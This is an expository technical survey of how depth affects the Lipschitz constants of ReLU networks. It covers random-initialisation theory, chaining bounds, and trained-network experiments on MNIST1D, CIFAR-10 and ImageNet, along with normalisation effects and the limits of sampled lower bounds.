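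Shi and colleagues use Z_i = T_i/2^i instead, which has the same 2^i pieces but slopes of only 1 and −1. Each can be computed from the one before by

Z_(i+1) = 2^(−(i+1)) − |Z_i − 2^(−(i+1))|.

This step folds the range of Z_i in half without stretching it. The number of pieces can therefore grow exponentially with depth without the function becoming steeper. The resulting network approximates x² to within 2^(−L) using L hidden layers of width 3. Its norm product is at most √(2e), about 2.33, compared with a true Lipschitz constant of 2 for x² on this interval.

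The second theorem concerns learning from n noisy observations. Shi and colleagues minimise the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the norm product, and assume that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The expected squared error then falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to a logarithmic factor, the best possible rate for functions of this smoothness. The required depth grows roughly like n^(d/(2s+d)), but the expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded. For d = 2 and s = 3, the error falls like n^(−3/4) and the depth grows like n^(1/4).

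In simulations with 500 observations and low noise, the penalty made the fitted networks less steep with little or no loss of accuracy. The slopes below are the largest that Shi and colleagues found on a grid.

| Test function | Slope without penalty | Slope with penalty | True slope | Squared error without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, one input | 20.8 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 0.0011 and 0.0011 |
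| Product of cosines, two inputs | 33.0 | 15.1 | 6.3 | 0.0141 and 0.0126 |

Limiting the norm product appears to require more depth for the same error. Without the limit, known networks of fixed width reach an error of order L^(−2s/d), compared with L^(−s/d) with it, ignoring logarithms. The smoothness condition is also demanding for many inputs. For images with 784 pixels, s would have to exceed 393.

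A bound that does not grow with depth can still be enormous. For one part of the construction, the proof explicitly bounds the norm product by about 138 with one input, but by more than e^(10^12) with two. The slopes in the simulations were far smaller, so the theorem is useful for its rates and not for the numerical value of its constant.

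## Depth in randomly initialised networks

Networks with the same layer norms can be steep or flat at any depth, so the effect of depth depends on the weights a network actually has. Training starts from random weights, usually from He initialisation. With such weights, the gradient at a given input has about the same length at every depth if the network is much wider than it is deep. The steepest gradient over all inputs grows with the depth L, but only like the square root of ln L in very wide networks without biases.

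In the results below, all hidden layers, including the first, have independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 2/N, and the single output has weights of variance 1. The original He scheme instead sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to each layer. It differs only in the first and last matrices, and it makes every Lipschitz constant smaller by a factor of √(d/2), where d is the number of inputs to the network.

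### Squared length at a fixed input

Suppose a vector v enters a hidden layer of N neurons with zero biases. Each neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2‖v‖²/N. ReLU replaces this input with zero half the time, which cancels the factor of 2, so the neuron's squared output is ‖v‖²/N on average. The layer's output vector therefore has an average squared length of ‖v‖².

The Jacobian is harder to analyse because its masks depend on the same weights as its matrices. Hanin and Nica (2018) remove this dependence with a symmetry argument in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*. Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias switches the neuron between on and off, and the flipped values are as likely as the original ones. At a fixed input, each neuron is therefore on with probability 1/2. Hanin and Nica prove that replacing all the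 masks with independent coin flips does not change the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values. The biases can be random too, if their distribution is symmetric around zero.

One layer of the Jacobian, D_l W_l, then multiplies the squared length of a vector by

(2/N)(s_1 g_1² + ... + s_N g_N²),

where the g_i are standard Gaussian numbers and the s_i are coin flips with values 0 and 1. Each term s_i g_i² has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2, so its variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. The whole factor therefore has mean 1 and variance (4/N²) × N × 5/4 = 5/N.

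This differs greatly from the layer's operator norm. A wide N-by-N matrix with these weights has norm about 2√2 (2.83), so the product bound grows by about that factor per hidden layer. But the matrix stretches only a few directions that much, and in a random network these directions do not tend to line up from one layer to the next.

### Log-normal fluctuations

After L layers, the squared stretch is a product of L independent factors. Its logarithm is a sum, so it is roughly Gaussian when there are many layers. Hanin and Nica prove that its mean is close to −β/2 and its variance close to β, where

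β = 5(1/N_1 + ... + 1/N_L)

and N_l is the width of layer l. With equal widths, β = 5L/N, in agreement with the variance of 5/N per layer. For the logarithm of the stretch itself, without the square, the mean is −β/4 and the variance β/4. Symmetric weights that are not Gaussian add only a small correction, which comes from the first layer.

The theorem applies to one fixed direction carried forward from the input. Working backwards from a single output gives nearly the same result for the gradient. The gradient's average squared length is d, and the logarithm of its squared length has a variance of about 5L/N + 2/d. The extra 2/d comes from the gradient's d coordinates and does not depend on depth.

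| Hidden layers | Width | β | Median stretch | Range for 95% of networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.79 to 1.23 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 to 1.77 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 2.6 |

The average squared stretch is 1 in every row. In the last row, most networks shrink the chosen direction, but a few stretch it enough to keep the average at 1. The average fourth power of the stretch is e^β, which is about 148 in the last row.

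The ratio of depth to width therefore matters more than depth alone. If the width goes to infinity first, the fluctuations disappear. If the width stays fixed while the depth grows, the stretch goes to zero. (Hanin and Nica print the limit of the logarithm as plus infinity, but each layer's contribution is negative on average, so it is minus infinity.)

In very narrow networks, whole layers also switch off. With 5 neurons per layer, each layer has a 1/32 chance of being entirely off at a given input, so about 96% of networks with 100 hidden layers have zero gradient there. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves a related result about the function as a whole: some sufficiently deep random networks have a constant probability of computing a nearly constant function. At constant depth, random networks over a large range of widths behave locally like random linear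 functions, so small changes to an input can change the output a lot.

### The length of an image curve

A network turns a curve of inputs into a curve of outputs. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* that, under standard He initialisation, the expected length of the output curve does not grow with depth. Earlier papers had claimed that the length grows exponentially with depth, and used this to explain the power of deep networks.

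A short piece of the input curve with length dx and direction u becomes a piece of length ‖Ju‖dx, where J is the Jacobian there. The expected length of the whole image is therefore the original length times the average stretch. For a log-normal stretch with the mean and variance above, that average is

exp(−β/4 + β/8) = exp(−β/8) = exp(−5L/(8N)).

This is the depth factor in the theorem. The full formula also contains the square root of the ratio of output to input dimension and a constant close to 1. The squared mean and the variance of the length are both at most the ratio of output to input dimension at any depth.

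Hanin and colleagues tested the formula on networks with five inputs and five outputs. For each architecture, they drew 500 sets of random weights and measured the length of the image of a line segment. The average length fell slightly with depth, and fell faster in narrower networks. They also compared networks with 20 neurons in every hidden layer to networks whose hidden layers alternated between 30 and 10. The average width is the same, but the average reciprocal width is 0.05 in the first kind and 0.067 in the second. For 12 hidden layers, the formula gives a depth factor of 0.69 for the constant-width networks and 0.61 for the alternating ones, because the extra shrinkage from the 10-neuron layers outweighs the reduced shrinkage from the 30-neuron layers.

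The earlier claim came partly from a misprint. The original result was a lower bound on the expected length that, for weights of variance σ²/N, grows or shrinks with depth like

(σ√N / (2√N + 1))^L.

A printed version of the lower bound left out the 2 in the denominator. With He initialisation, σ = √2, so in wide networks the factor per layer is about 0.71 with the 2 and 1.41 without it. The correct lower bound shrinks with depth, so it does not establish growth. Hanin and colleagues confirmed the misprint with the paper's authors.

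Changing the scale of the weights can bring back exponential growth. If all biases are zero, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the Jacobian on every region, including the steepest, by c^(L+1). With nonzero biases, the exact rule holds only if the biases in layer l are also multiplied by c^l. With 49 hidden layers, c = 1.1 gives the same factor of 117 as in the previous section, and raises the weight variance in the hidden layers from 2/N to 2.42/N. Halving the variance of every weight (c = 1/√2) gives a factor of 2^(−25), or about 3 × 10^(−8). The gentle dependence on depth is therefore specific to one weight scale.

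### From one region to all of them

The length of a curve's image under the network depends on the average stretch over the regions the curve crosses, so a short steep piece hardly affects it. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest region, and among a vast number of regions, one may be steep even if each has only a tiny chance of being so.

Let w be the output weights and J_h(x) the Jacobian of the hidden layers at input x. The length of the gradient at x is the largest value of w·J_h(x)z over all unit vectors z. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest value of w·v over the set V of all vectors v = J_h(x)z, with z a unit vector and x an input at which the Jacobian is correct.

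With the hidden weights fixed and w drawn at random, each w·v is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖v‖. The largest of M Gaussian variables with standard deviation s is about s√(2 ln M) if they are independent, and typically smaller if they are strongly correlated. The Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the lengths of the vectors in V and on how many of them differ substantially.

At a single input, the gradient has d coordinates of typical size 1, so its length is about √d, or 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. This length is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Dirksen and colleagues prove this lower bound for symmetric biases and widths of at least a constant times L² ln(eL). For networks with one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is between two fixed multiples of √d with high probability when N and d are not small, whatever the distribution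 of the biases, so the steepest region is not much steeper than a typical one.

### A sequence of upper bounds

The first upper bounds for deeper networks grew exponentially with depth. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers as a step in a theory of very wide networks. When N is at least d, this bound is about 2^L, up to logarithmic factors. The output weights have norm about √N, so the bound for the whole network is about 2^L√N, which also grows with width.

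The masked product from the section on layer norms gives a factor of 2 per layer. If half the neurons in each layer are on, D_l W_l D_(l−1) keeps an N/2-by-N/2 block of the weight matrix, and that block has norm about 2. Keeping the masks lowers the factor from 2.83 to 2, but the bound still assumes that the output direction each layer stretches most lines up with the input direction the next layer stretches most.

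Geuchen and colleagues removed the factor √N. Their bound is of order

C^L √(L d ln(N/d)),

where C is a constant. In the version for the average Lipschitz constant, C = 2√2, the norm of a hidden weight matrix. The bound allows any biases and needs only N > d + 2. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright had already shown in 2021 that exponential growth is avoidable in a special case. For zero biases and extremely wide networks, they proved a bound of order √(d ln N), with no dependence on depth except through the width condition.

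In the version released in October 2026, Dirksen and colleagues show that, for zero biases, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant lies with high probability between c√(d ln(eL)) and C√(d ln(eL)), where the constants c and C do not depend on d, L or N. The table compares the conditions on width. Its last column sets every unspecified constant to 1, although the true constants may be much larger.

| Result | Order of the bound | Biases | Width required | For d = 10 and L = 5 |
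|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, Geuchen and colleagues | C^L √(L d ln(N/d)) | any | more than d + 2 | 13 |
| Lower, Geuchen and colleagues | √d | symmetric | d L² | 250 |
| Upper, Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright | √(d ln N) | zero | d⁴ L ln⁴ N | 1.5 × 10^10 |
| Upper, Dirksen and colleagues | √(d ln(eL)) | zero | d L⁴ ln²(eL) | 43,000 |
| Lower, Dirksen and colleagues | √(d ln(eL)) | any | d L⁶ ln(eL) | 410,000 |

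These widths are far larger than those ordinarily used in practice. For MNIST images and three hidden layers, the condition for the new upper bound requires about 280,000 neurons per layer. The theorem does not cover a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. For such a network, the proven upper bound still grows exponentially with depth, although the network's Lipschitz constant may not.

### Why counting patterns overcounts

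Geuchen and colleagues bound the set V in two steps. The length of every vector in V is at most the product of the hidden layer norms, which gives the factor C^L. They then treat each activation pattern as a separate chance for a steep gradient. By the bound from the section on regions, there are at most (eN/(d+1))^(L(d+1)) patterns, so the logarithm of their number is at most about L d ln(N/d). The square root of this quantity is the other factor in their bound.

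This union over patterns treats nearly identical gradients as if they were unrelated. Without biases, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a random hyperplane through the origin. If two inputs on the unit sphere are 0.01 apart, the hyperplane separates them with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, or about 0.003. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, about three on average change state between the two inputs, so the inputs usually have different patterns but almost the same Jacobian.

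Dirksen and colleagues measure how similar the Jacobians are. If a fraction δ of a layer's neurons change state, they carry roughly a fraction δ of the squared length passing through the layer. The resulting change to the vector is about √δ times its length. The difference between two Jacobians is a sum of L terms, each of which changes the mask in one layer:

J_h(x) − J_h(y) = Σ (later layers at x) × (D_j(x) − D_j(y)) W_j × (earlier layers at y).

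The total difference is therefore at most about L√δ, up to logarithmic factors. The Jacobians differ by at most γ if the inputs are within about γ²/L² of each other.

Covering the unit sphere with points this closely spaced takes roughly (L²/γ²)^d points, so the logarithm of their number is about 2d ln(L/γ). This logarithm doesn't depend on the width and grows only logarithmically with the depth. For d = 10, L = 10 and two million neurons per layer, the logarithm of the pattern count is about 1,440, while that of the number of points needed for γ = 1/2 is about 60, ignoring constants.

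Chaining, a standard technique for the maximum of many correlated random numbers, combines these counts at all levels of precision. It starts from a coarse approximation of each vector in V and adds a series of corrections, the k-th of which has length about 2^(−k). The number of possible corrections increases with k, but their size falls faster. The largest contribution at step k is about

2^(−k) √(d ln(2^k L)),

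and the sum over all k is of order √(d ln(eL)).

The estimate of how many neurons change state fails at the finest scales, so Dirksen and colleagues go back to counting patterns, but only for corrections shorter than 1/√(L ln(N/d)). Multiplying that length by the old factor √(L d ln(N/d)) gives √d, so counting patterns no longer adds a factor of √(L ln(N/d)).

The same covering removes the exponential factor C^L. At any fixed input, the norm of J_h exceeds a certain constant with probability at most exp(−cN/L²), if d is at most N/L² and N is large enough compared with L² ln(eL). In a wide enough network, this probability is so small that the bound holds at every point of the covering at once. The Jacobian at any other input is close to the Jacobian at one of these points. The vectors in V therefore have bounded length at every depth, even though the product of the layer norms grows exponentially.

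### Why the logarithm of depth is real

The upper bound does not show whether the steepest region becomes steeper with depth. An earlier version of the paper by Dirksen and colleagues gave only a lower bound of order √d. They gave that version to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked whether the logarithmic gap could be closed. The model suggested comparing outputs at pairs of inputs a small distance apart and drafted a proof, which the researchers checked and rewrote.

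The proof fixes a direction ν and a step h of order 1/L. For an input x on the part of the unit sphere perpendicular to ν, it considers the average slope between two nearby points,

(f(x + hν) − f(x − hν)) / (2h).

The part of the sphere perpendicular to ν can hold N points separated by distances of at least order 1/L, where ln N is of order d ln(eL). Dirksen and colleagues show that the hidden layers produce clearly different difference vectors at any two of these points. Given the hidden weights, the slopes at the points are Gaussian and not too strongly correlated, so the largest slope is of order √(d ln(eL)). The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as this slope.

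The gradient of a deep random network therefore changes substantially over a distance of about 1/L. Adding layers does not increase the average gradient norm, but it increases the number of nearly independent gradients, which makes a large one more likely.

| Hidden layers | √(ln(eL)) | √L | (2√2)^L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 10 | 1.4 × 10^45 |
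| 1,000 | 2.8 | 32 | 3.5 × 10^451 |

The factor rises only from 1 to about 2.4 as the number of hidden layers increases from 1 to 100. This describes only the order of growth, because the constants c and C are unspecified. If they differ by more than a factor of 2.4, the theorem alone does not imply that a particular network with 100 hidden layers is steeper than one with a single hidden layer. The required width also rises steeply with L, so the rows differ in width as well as depth.

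### Other norms

The bounds cover every p-norm on the inputs. The typical and steepest gradients are close in some norms and far apart in others. The table gives the orders of magnitude, with the gradient measured in the dual norm.

| Norm on inputs | Gradient at a fixed input | Lipschitz constant, zero biases |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate (p = ∞) | d | d √(ln(eL)) |
| Euclidean (p = 2) | √d | √(d ln(eL)) |
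| Sum of coordinates (p = 1) | √(ln d) | √(d ln(eL)) |

For p between 2 and infinity, the Lipschitz constant is of order d^(1−1/p) √(ln(eL)). For p between 1 and 2, it has the same order as in the Euclidean case.

The sum norm differs because its Lipschitz constant is the largest coordinate of any gradient. At a fixed input with 784 coordinates, the largest is typically about 3.4. But each coordinate takes so many nearly independent values across the regions searched that one of them reaches the order of √d, which is 28 here. In the Euclidean norm, a typical gradient already has length √d, and searching over regions multiplies this by only √(ln(eL)).

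The lower bound was hardest to prove for p below 2, where the earlier version required a width of C^L d L^(4L+10), up to logarithmic factors. The new proof requires the same width, d L⁶ ln(eL), for all norms.

### What nonzero biases change

The lower bound also holds with any biases. Far from the origin, the biases become negligible compared with the weighted inputs, so f(rx)/r approaches f_0(x) as r grows, where f_0 is the same network with its biases set to zero. Rescaling the input and the output by the same factor does not change the slopes, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at least that of f_0. This is true for every ReLU network, not only for random ones.

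The upper bound is harder. Without biases, a positive multiple of an input has the same activation pattern as the input itself, so the unit sphere meets every region. With biases, there may be steep regions near the origin that have no counterpart in f_0, and the proof has to cover a whole ball of inputs. For independent biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and tails no heavier than exponential, Dirksen and colleagues obtain an upper bound of order

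√d (√L + √(ln N)).

Gaussian biases and biases uniform on an interval around zero both qualify. The width must satisfy the condition for the zero-bias upper bound and exceed d L³ times several logarithmic factors. With 100 hidden layers of 10^13 neurons each, √L + √(ln N) is about 15.5, compared with 2.4 for √(ln(eL)) in the lower bound.

Much of this gap may come from the proof. With high probability, every hidden matrix has norm below 3, so the proof allows the effect of the biases to triple at each layer. It therefore guarantees that the biases are negligible only at distances of order 3^L or more. Covering a ball of that radius takes about 3^(Ld) times as many points as covering the unit ball, and the square root of the logarithm of that number gives the √L. The radius also increases with the width, which gives the √(ln N). A typical vector keeps its length from layer to layer instead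 of tripling, so the radius actually needed may be much smaller. The bound is still a large improvement on C^L, because the product of layer norms appears only inside a logarithm.

Multiplying all the biases by the same positive factor does not affect the bound, just as it does not affect the slopes.

### Smooth activations

*Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer, 2026) gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of networks with Gaussian weights and smooth activation functions, which exclude ReLU because of its kink. The bound does not increase with width but grows exponentially with depth. Since it is an upper bound, it does not show that these networks actually become exponentially steep. The proof, like the ReLU proof, uses chaining over a covering.

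Evangelidis and Krahmer say that earlier theory gave only bounds that grow logarithmically with width. The October 2026 result has since removed this growth for ReLU networks without biases, but it requires a minimum width that increases with depth. The bounds for ReLU networks with biases still grow logarithmically with width.

The smooth result also extends to lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network stay close to their initial values while the network learns. Dirksen and colleagues leave a similar extension for ReLU networks to future work. Ordinary training can move the weights much further. In small ReLU networks, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) found that the sampled lower bound showed a trend with depth after training but not at initialisation.

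## Depth in trained networks

Training makes a network much steeper than it was at initialisation. In a 2023 experiment by Khromov and Singh, deeper networks started out flatter than shallow ones and ended up steeper. Their paper, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracks three numbers. The average Jacobian norm is the mean of ‖J(x)‖ over the training inputs, the sampled lower bound is the largest ‖J(x)‖ among them, and the product bound multiplies the layer norms. They always satisfy

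average Jacobian norm ≤ sampled lower bound ≤ global constant ≤ product bound,

but the global constant can follow a different trend from any of the other three.

### Two to five hidden layers

Khromov and Singh used MNIST1D, a dataset with ten classes and 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. They trained ReLU networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons and no biases, with four runs for each depth. They trained the networks to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class. They stopped training when the gradient of the loss was close to zero, or after 300,000 passes through the data.

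After training, all three numbers rose with depth from two hidden layers onwards. Khromov and Singh fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each number against the logarithm of depth. A slope of s means the number grows in proportion to L^s, where L is the number of hidden layers, so going from two to five hidden layers multiplies it by 2.5^s.

| Number | Slope after training | Factor from 2 to 5 layers | Slope at initialisation | Factor from 2 to 5 layers |
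|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3.33 | 21 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Sampled lower bound | 2.03 | 6.4 | −2.52 | 0.10 |
| Average Jacobian norm | 1.19 | 3.0 | −2.84 | 0.07 |

After training, the sampled bound grew roughly with the square of the depth, while the average grew only slightly faster than the depth itself. The gap between the network's slope at the steepest training input and its slope at a typical one therefore widened with depth.

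Four depths are too few to establish a power law. Exponential growth by a factor of 1.86 per layer would also give a 6.4-fold increase over three added layers. At 50 hidden layers, the sampled bound would be about 700 times that of the two-layer network under the power law, and about 8 × 10^12 times under exponential growth.

The networks that Scaman and Virmaux trained to test SeqLip showed a weaker trend, with little change from three to six hidden layers and a clear rise only at nine. These networks learned a fixed function, and the slopes of that function limit how steep a good fit needs to be. Cross-entropy sets no such limit, because once a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss. Doubling every score doubles the Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction. The slopes in the table are for raw scores, so part of the growth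 may come from larger scores rather than sharper boundaries between classes.

### Why the values fell with depth before training

With He initialisation, a gradient keeps about the same length at every depth if the network is wide enough. But in this experiment, the average Jacobian norm fell by a factor of 13.5 between two and five hidden layers. Khromov and Singh do not state how they drew the initial weights, but the numbers fit the default in PyTorch, which they used. PyTorch draws the weights of a linear layer uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. These weights have variance 1/(3n), a sixth of the 2/n that He initialisation uses.

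In a network without biases, each extra layer shrinks the Jacobian by a further factor of √6 under the PyTorch default initialisation compared with He initialisation. Three extra layers give a factor of 14.7, close to the measured 13.5. The product bound provides a second check. A wide hidden matrix has norm about 2.83 under He initialisation and about 1.15 under the PyTorch default, so three extra layers should multiply the bound by about 23 under He initialisation and 1.5 under the PyTorch default. The measured factor was 1.3, close to the PyTorch prediction.

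At He scale, the same networks' initial changes would have been 14.7 times as large. From two to five hidden layers, the average would have grown by a factor of 1.09, the sampled bound by 1.5 and the product bound by 19. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, although its theorems require far wider networks. If the weights did come from the PyTorch default, the steep fall comes from their small scale and does not contradict the theory.

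### The constant keeps growing during training

The bounds grow during training, so if deeper networks need more or fewer passes through the data to meet the stopping rule, some of the measured depth effect may be an effect of training time. For networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on the same data, the sampled bound grew 63-fold during training and the product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the sampled bound grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold. In one run with 256 neurons, the sampled bound was 0.37 at the start, 9.9 after 10,000 passes and 19.4 after 50,000.

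The training setup also affects the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh found far larger constants with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, than with plain stochastic gradient descent. Squared-error loss gave slightly smaller constants than cross-entropy. The sampled bound grew roughly as the number of training examples to the power 0.37. In a residual network, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the bound.

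Khromov and Singh also derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows in proportion to the number of training steps, but the derivation has a gap. It bounds the difference between any two outputs, then divides by the diameter of the input set. This does not bound the slope between nearby inputs, because a narrow zigzag can be steep while its values stay in a small range. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) instead models the constant's evolution with a stochastic differential equation that includes the random effects of training. The model's predictions closely match the observed constants, but the paper notes that how the constant evolves is still not fully understood.

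### Adding width produces a peak

Making a network wider has a different effect from making it deeper. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. The table gives results from one run.

| Channels in the first layer | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

The bound peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a network can fit all its training data. Khromov and Singh place the threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of training images, which in this experiment is between 11 and 12 channels. Test error often peaks there too and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. A network at the threshold has barely enough parameters to fit every training point and may need steep slopes to do so. A larger network can fit the same points in many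 ways, and training tends to find smoother fits.

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found the same peak in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. They trained the first two on data with up to 20% noisy labels, without batch normalisation or weight decay. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root mean square of the Jacobian norm over the training data, a lower bound that can be far below the maximum. If the Jacobian norm is 100 at one image in 10,000 and 1 at all the others, the root mean square is only 1.41. The product bound, which is an upper bound, also peaked near the threshold for the convolutional networks and ResNets.

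Gamba and colleagues relate the peak to the output's sensitivity to the weights. Let g be the gradient of a scalar output with respect to the numbers entering the first layer's ReLUs. The gradient with respect to the input x has norm at most ‖W_1‖‖g‖, and the gradient with respect to the first weight matrix W_1 has norm ‖g‖‖x‖. So if ‖W_1‖ is not large and the training inputs are not close to zero, an output that is insensitive to small changes in the weights is also insensitive to small changes in those inputs. In their experiments, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also peaked near the threshold.

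The number of parameters alone cannot explain the depth results. For one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST1D, the threshold is at 80 neurons, or 4,000 weights, and widening them beyond it lowered the sampled bound. The network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons already has 7,296 weights, yet adding more layers raised the bound. The network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons has 3,200 weights and so is near the peak, which may be why the upward trend began only at two layers.

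### ResNet50 and normalisation layers

The largest gap between the bounds came from ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, skip connections and batch normalisation. Khromov and Singh trained three copies on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed the sampled bound on 200,000 of the photographs. The product bound was of order 10^27 before training, and during training it came to exceed the sampled bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. This is a factor of about 6.3 per layer if spread evenly over the 50 layers. The experiment used a single depth, so it does not show how the true constant of a residual network changes as layers are added.

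Batch normalisation contributes to the looseness. During training, it rescales each feature (one coordinate of a layer's output) to a standard size across a batch of examples. After training, it uses fixed statistics, so it is an affine map. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives its slope, apart from a learned scale factor, as 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. The slope is large only for features with small variance.

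Suppose a layer has the weight matrix diag(1, 0.01) and its inputs have variance 1. Its second output has standard deviation 0.01, and normalisation multiplies it by about 100. Together, the two steps are close to the identity, which has norm 1, but the product of their separate norms is about 100. Khromov and Singh bound each normalisation layer by the largest factor by which it scales any feature, so their product can include this kind of overestimate. Merging each fixed normalisation into the preceding weight matrix would remove it.

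During training, batch normalisation makes the output for one example depend on the rest of the batch, so the network maps whole batches to whole batches. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant of this map can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and there are no ReLUs. They extend the result to ReLU networks.

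A case with two features shows the mechanism. The batch is a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature, and normalisation divides each column by its length. If the angle between the two columns is a small θ, a layer that rotates the two features by 30 degrees and then normalises them increases the angle to about 2θ. Exactly parallel columns stay parallel. So if two batches are a tiny distance δ apart, one with parallel columns and the other with nearly parallel ones, their outputs are about 2^m δ apart after m layers, as long as the angle remains small.

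The theorem shows that such weights exist but does not show that training finds them. Soleymani and colleagues also tested classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Noise that raised an image's matrix rank by adding new singular directions reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. This supports the mechanism, but the tests measured accuracy, confidence and margins, not Lipschitz constants. The theorem also does not directly apply to a finished classifier with fixed statistics, which is piecewise affine in each input.

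For residual networks, *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) applies the 1/L branch scaling described earlier to changes in the weights. With that scaling, the effect of a small change in one block on later blocks stays bounded at every depth. This guarantee assumes that the steepness of the unscaled branches stays bounded, and it does not show how steep trained networks become.

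### How far to trust the steepest sampled point

Khromov and Singh argue that the sampled bound is close to what they call the effective constant, the largest Jacobian norm on and around the data distribution. They illustrate this with a two-input classifier that has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on 45 points from three overlapping clusters. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, and searching a grid of a million points over the square from −5 to 5 raised it only to 144.2. The product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to those boundaries.

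Searching this example is easier than it looks. Khromov and Singh describe their fully connected ReLU networks as having no biases. The Jacobian of such a network depends only on the input's direction from the origin, so the grid search in effect covered a circle. They also tried a grid from −10 to 10 and again found 144.2. Without biases, that grid covers the same directions as the first, so it adds no independent evidence. An ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, far too many for a dense search.

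They made several further checks on larger problems:

- On MNIST1D, they added the test set and a million weighted averages of pairs of examples. The maximum stayed much closer to the sampled bound than to the product bound.
- For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at these new points were higher, but by less than a factor of two.
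- For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they moved each image by up to 0.5 in the direction of a strong adversarial attack. The maximum changed by between −6% and +5%.
- On MNIST1D, they added random noise to the inputs, which changed the maximum little.

These results make it less likely that steep regions are common near the data. But none of the checks searches directly for a large Jacobian. The adversarial attack, for example, looks for inputs with a high loss, and Khromov and Singh found almost no correlation (0.03) between an image's loss and its Jacobian norm for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

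The sampled maximum also keeps rising as the sample grows. For ResNet18, the maximum was computed on random subsets of the ImageNet training set and then averaged across subsets.

| Images sampled | Average maximum |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 |
| 100,000 | 235.0 |
| 200,000 | 249.3 |
| 400,000 | 262.2 |
| All, about 1.2 million | 279 |

Each doubling of the sample, up to 400,000 images, raises the maximum by 13 or 14. The maximum over 200,000 images is 10.5% below the maximum over the full training set, but the full-set maximum is itself only a sampled lower bound.

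A random sample can miss a small steep region. If the region contains a fraction q of the data distribution, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of hitting the region, q must be at least 0.075% with 4,000 samples, or 0.0015% with 200,000. An attacker who chooses inputs deliberately can use a much smaller region.

No finite sample can rule out steep regions. For any trained ReLU network and any finite set of inputs, projecting the inputs onto a line gives finitely many points with gaps between them. Three extra neurons in the first layer can build a narrow tent-shaped function that is zero outside one of these gaps, and one extra neuron in each later layer can carry it to the output. The new network has the same outputs and Jacobians at every sampled input, but the sides of the tent can be arbitrarily steep.

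Researchers have used exact methods to determine whether training produces such hidden steep regions, but only in small networks. In the MNIST comparison by Jordan and Dimakis, random sampling underestimated the exact local constant by 42% on average, less than a factor of two. Those networks had 60 hidden neurons, and no comparable check is feasible for ResNet50. The sampled bound is good evidence about steepness at typical inputs but weaker evidence about the worst case.

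### Inferring regional constants from training steps

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the Jacobian at every ImageNet training image takes almost as much as a full training run. Loukas and colleagues show that ordinary training steps already contain much of this information.

The input and the first-layer biases enter the network together, as W_1x + b_1. For a single output, the gradient with respect to the input is therefore gᵀW_1, where g is the gradient with respect to b_1. A step of stochastic gradient descent on one example changes b_1 by the learning rate times the derivative of the loss times g. Dividing the length of the change by the two known factors gives ‖g‖, and then

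σ_min ‖g‖ ≤ regional constant at x ≤ σ_max ‖g‖,

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of W_1.

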